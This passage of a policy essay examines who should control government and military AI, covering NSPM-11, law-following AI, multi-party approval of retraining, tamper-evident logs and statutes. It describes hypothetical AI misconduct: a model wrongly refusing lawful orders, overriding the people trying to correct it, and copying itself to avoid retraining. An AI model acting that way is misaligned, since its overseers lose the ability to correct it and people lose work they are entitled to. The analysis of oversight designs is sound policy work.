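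Private control could also become a serious danger. If one company hosted the models that a dozen armies relied on, its chief executive could threaten to cut off any army's access during a war, and voters could not remove him. Davidson and his co-authors take this possibility seriously because the people best placed to plant a secret loyalty in a model work for its developer. Amodei lists AI companies, including by implication his own, among those who might abuse the technology. UIC Law Library criticizes him for still treating the commercial race as inevitable rather than as a choice that leaders like him have made.

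An elected government, by contrast, has to answer for what it does. In NSPM-11, Trump attributes public trust in the military to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability". The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". By that definition, an order with an unlawful aim falls outside the chain of command. Section 2(d) makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties "at every level of command" and forbids using AI to censor free speech. A colonel who gives an illegal order can face a court martial, while an engineer who quietly tightens a vendor's filter usually faces no comparable penalty. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI office, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum emphasises "the right things about testing,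 steerability, and controllability".

Supporters of this view can also point to the dangers of AI that refuses orders on its own judgment. A ship's defensive system that mistook an incoming missile for an airliner and declined to fire could get the crew killed. An enemy could trick such a system into treating its orders as illegal by planting forged legal documents or false reports of civilians near a target. A human officer who makes that mistake disables one unit, but a model could make it in every unit at once. Whoever trains the system to refuse would also be setting military policy for the whole country.

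AI safety researchers have a related worry that developers may train an AI badly without noticing, so they want it to accept correction. A model that would override a general's orders based on its own judgment may also override the people who try to repair it. Semafor's summary of Amodei's essay lists AI seizing power and autocratic states using AI for repression as separate dangers, and a measure against one can make the other worse.

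This last worry applies more to resistance than to refusal. A model can refuse to compile a list of the government's opponents and still let its operators shut it down or retrain it. The decision then stays with people, but they have to take a further step, such as doing the work themselves or ordering a retraining, which others may witness. A model that copied itself elsewhere to avoid retraining would be far more dangerous, even if it had good reasons.

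Both sides want AI to follow lawful orders, but they disagree, mainly about who should decide whether an order is lawful when it is given. The democratic argument is convincing when a vendor wants to forbid something that Congress and the courts allow. It is weaker when an unlawful order comes from the top of the chain of command, because the people who should stop it work for the person who gave it. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that NSPM-11 places accountability within the military chain of command and not with outside regulators. Under Section 7(c), the memorandum also creates no right enforceable in court against the government or its officials. Much therefore depends on Horowitz's condition that the people enforcing the memorandum respect checks and balances. A vendor's veto has a similar weakness, because it depends on the conscience of a few executives.

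### Ways to divide control

Several designs try to keep AI correctable without giving one person full control of it. Some put the check in the model, others in the procedure for changing it, in its records or in the law.

#### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposes AI agents that are loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. In high-stakes settings such as government, the agents would refuse to violate core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The paper contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever it suited their principal. Older proposals would have translated legal rules into computer code, which works poorly for words such as "reasonable". O'Keefe and his co-authors think this is no longer necessary because language models can read and apply ordinary legal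 texts. They would also place legal duties on the AI agents themselves, without treating them as people with rights.

Section 2(c) of NSPM-11 offers some support for the idea by directing agencies to assure that AI technologies "operate, in accordance with applicable laws, government policies, and guidance". An agency could meet that requirement by supervising its staff or by buying a model that refuses illegal orders. The wording doesn't settle what a model should do if a policy conflicts with a law.

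Such a model would need to be extremely accurate. Suppose one request in 10,000 is unlawful, and the model refuses 99% of unlawful requests and only 0.1% of lawful ones. Out of a million requests, it correctly refuses 99 and wrongly refuses about 1,000. About ten of every eleven refusals would be mistakes, and users would soon press for a way around them. Having the model pause and send these roughly 1,100 cases to a lawyer would be more practical, as long as the lawyer doesn't report to the person who made the request.

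A user could defeat the design by lying about the facts or by splitting an illegal task into harmless-looking parts. A request for the addresses of 500 people looks routine if the model isn't told that all 500 attended the same protest. Government lawyers could defeat the design with a secret opinion that declares the programme legal. If the model accepts such opinions, it offers no protection against a president with cooperative lawyers, and if it rejects them, it is interpreting the law for itself. Anyone who holds the model's weights could also retrain it to stop refusing.

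#### Approval by several parties

To prevent that, a government could require several people to approve any retraining or removal of safeguards. Its servers would run only models that carry a valid signature, made with a secret key split among the approvers. In 1979 Adi Shamir showed how to split a key into n shares so that any k of them restore it and fewer reveal nothing. For k = 2, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one other point on the line. Any two holders can work out the line from their points, but a single point is consistent with every possible key. With newer methods, the holders can sign using their shares, so nobody ever has the whole key.

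An agency might give the five shares to its director, its general counsel, its inspector general, a judge and the vendor, and require three of them to make a change. If each holder independently had a 10% chance of agreeing to an improper change, the chance of at least three agreeing would be less than 1%. Blocking a change would also take three refusals (n − k + 1), so the vendor could not block one alone. The arrangement might therefore satisfy the ban in NSPM-11 on vendors that can disable or degrade a system, while still letting the vendor know about every change.

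The main drawback is delay. If each holder is reachable 80% of the time, at least three of the five are reachable 94% of the time, so about one urgent repair in 17 would have to wait. That delay is acceptable for retraining a report-ranking model but not for firing at a missile. A sensible rule might require several people to approve any extension of what a system may do, but let one person pause it. Even that rule could go wrong for a defensive weapon, because an enemy would benefit from bribing a single person to pause it.

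American nuclear forces show the limits of shared approval. Two people must act together to carry out a launch, which prevents a single officer from starting a war, but the president alone can order the launch. Anyone who appoints and dismisses the key holders can defeat shared approval, since three officials who all depend on the president for their jobs may approve whatever the president wants. An insider could also bypass the approvals by copying the model's weights to servers that don't check signatures.

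#### Tamper-evident logs

A log can record what people did with a model, but the people who run the system may be able to edit it. To make edits detectable, a computer calculates a short fingerprint, or hash, of each entry together with the previous fingerprint. Changing the entry for 3 March then changes its fingerprint and all the later ones. An administrator could recalculate the whole chain, so the agency should send the latest fingerprint to outsiders every hour. An inspector general and a congressional committee could hold these fingerprints without seeing any classified text. If they later obtained the log, they could check whether anyone had rewritten it.

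The method detects changes to the log but not omissions, so a unit could run a second copy of the model with logging switched off and leave no record. The log is also useless unless someone with authority reads it, and the president has considerable power over the readers. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Who watches the watchdogs?* that Trump has fired nearly 20 inspectors general and that in 2025 his administration put a hold on money for the council that coordinates them. In *The identity crisis threatening federal watchdogs*, Lerner (2026) describes the remaining inspectors general as caught between the executive branch's priorities and their legal independence.

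The president also nominates the head of GAO. In November Trump chose Eric Ueland, the deputy director of OMB, for the 15-year term. Ueland said "I'm not here as a plant" and promised to oversee the administration he had helped run, according to Government Executive. If the Senate confirms him, he will decide how aggressively GAO seeks records from his former colleagues.

#### Limits set by statute

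A statute can forbid a use even if the contract allows it, and neither a new directive nor a waiver board can set the statute aside. The Senate committee's draft defence bill, for example, would stop the military from using AI to track people in the United States. A law also binds every vendor equally, so no company loses business by being the only one to insist on a limit. And a law avoids the objection that vendor limits are undemocratic, since elected legislators would have written it.

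A president can veto such a law, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto. After the law passes, government lawyers can read it narrowly in secret, or prosecutors can decline to enforce it. The victims may be unable to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign-intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or was certain to do so. Congress could make evasion harder by requiring agencies to report each use of the forbidden capability to it and by refusing to fund systems that keep no log, though a later majority could repeal both the law and these safeguards.

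How well each design works depends heavily on the rank of the person who orders the misuse:

| Who orders it | Law-following model | Approval by several parties | Tamper-evident log | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst acting alone | Refuses if it can see what the task is for | Stops the analyst from altering the model | Shows the request to a reviewer | Exposes the analyst to prosecution |
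| The head of an agency | Fails if the agency can retrain the model | Works if enough key holders are outside the agency | Works if outsiders hold the fingerprints and can get the log | Works if someone outside learns of the breach |
| The president | Fails if loyal officials can retrain the model or redefine what is lawful | Fails if the president can replace enough key holders | Works only if Congress or a court can get the log | Works only if Congress or a court enforces it |

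The designs are stronger together, because an agency head who wanted to retrain a law-following model would also need the other key holders' cooperation and would leave an entry in the log. But against a president, they all depend on a court or Congress being able to find out what happened.

### The order of 20 November

On 20 November 2026, Trump made that harder for Congress with an executive order, published by the White House as *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026). The order applies to every federal contractor and subcontractor, which means tens of thousands of businesses, according to *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding to Congress* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

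The order took effect immediately. A contractor must notify the White House of any "pending or future congressional request" about its communications or work with the executive branch. It must coordinate its response with the White House and the agencies, and withhold any communications they consider protected by executive privilege, the president's power to keep some deliberations confidential. A company that disobeys can lose its contracts and its eligibility for new ones. Higham (2026) explains in *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* that these penalties aren't automatic, because agencies have to consider which measure is appropriate.

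The White House accuses some congressional leaders of "harassing private companies" to get confidential information. It has a reasonable point about who should judge executive privilege. The privilege belongs to the president, and a software company can't easily tell which of its emails with an agency are covered, so some advance notice makes sense. Presidents of both parties have used the privilege against Congress.

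But the order lets officials under investigation decide first what investigators may see, and it came shortly before the investigations were due to begin. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January and have made government contracts, particularly at the Pentagon, one of their main targets. Earlier that week, the White House counsel, Will Scharf, had told agencies to get approval before their staff agree to testify.

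The order matters for AI because vendors know things that agencies may not volunteer. Suppose a committee suspects that an intelligence agency had a vendor loosen its filters so the agency could build files on journalists, and the agency declines to discuss it. Before the order, the committee could have asked the vendor for the agency's requests and the record of changes to the filters. The vendor might have refused, or classification might have prevented an answer, but the vendor could have decided for itself how to respond to an unclassified question. Now it must tell the White House about the inquiry, coordinate its answer, and withhold the agency's messages if officials assert privilege over them.

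The order does not forbid contractors to answer Congress. The duty to withhold covers privileged communications, so a vendor's own test results on a commercial model would often fall outside it. The company would still have to report a request about its government work. Congress can also issue subpoenas and challenge a claim of privilege in court. But a vendor under subpoena would have to choose between an existential risk to the business now and contempt proceedings later, as Tillipman (2026) describes it in *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority*. Vendors have seen from the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic how quickly the risk to their business can arise.

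The order also weakens the democratic argument against vendor limits. Thayer wants accountable officials to decide how the military uses AI, and much of their accountability between elections comes from Congress. If the executive branch can restrict both what vendors do with their models and what vendors tell legislators, voters have less evidence for judging how it uses AI.

A court may narrow the order or strike it down, but its ruling could come too late for an investigation. In April 2019 a House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, who had been White House counsel in Trump's first term. He answered the committee's questions in June 2021, after two years of litigation over whether he had to appear. By then that Congress had ended and Trump had left office.
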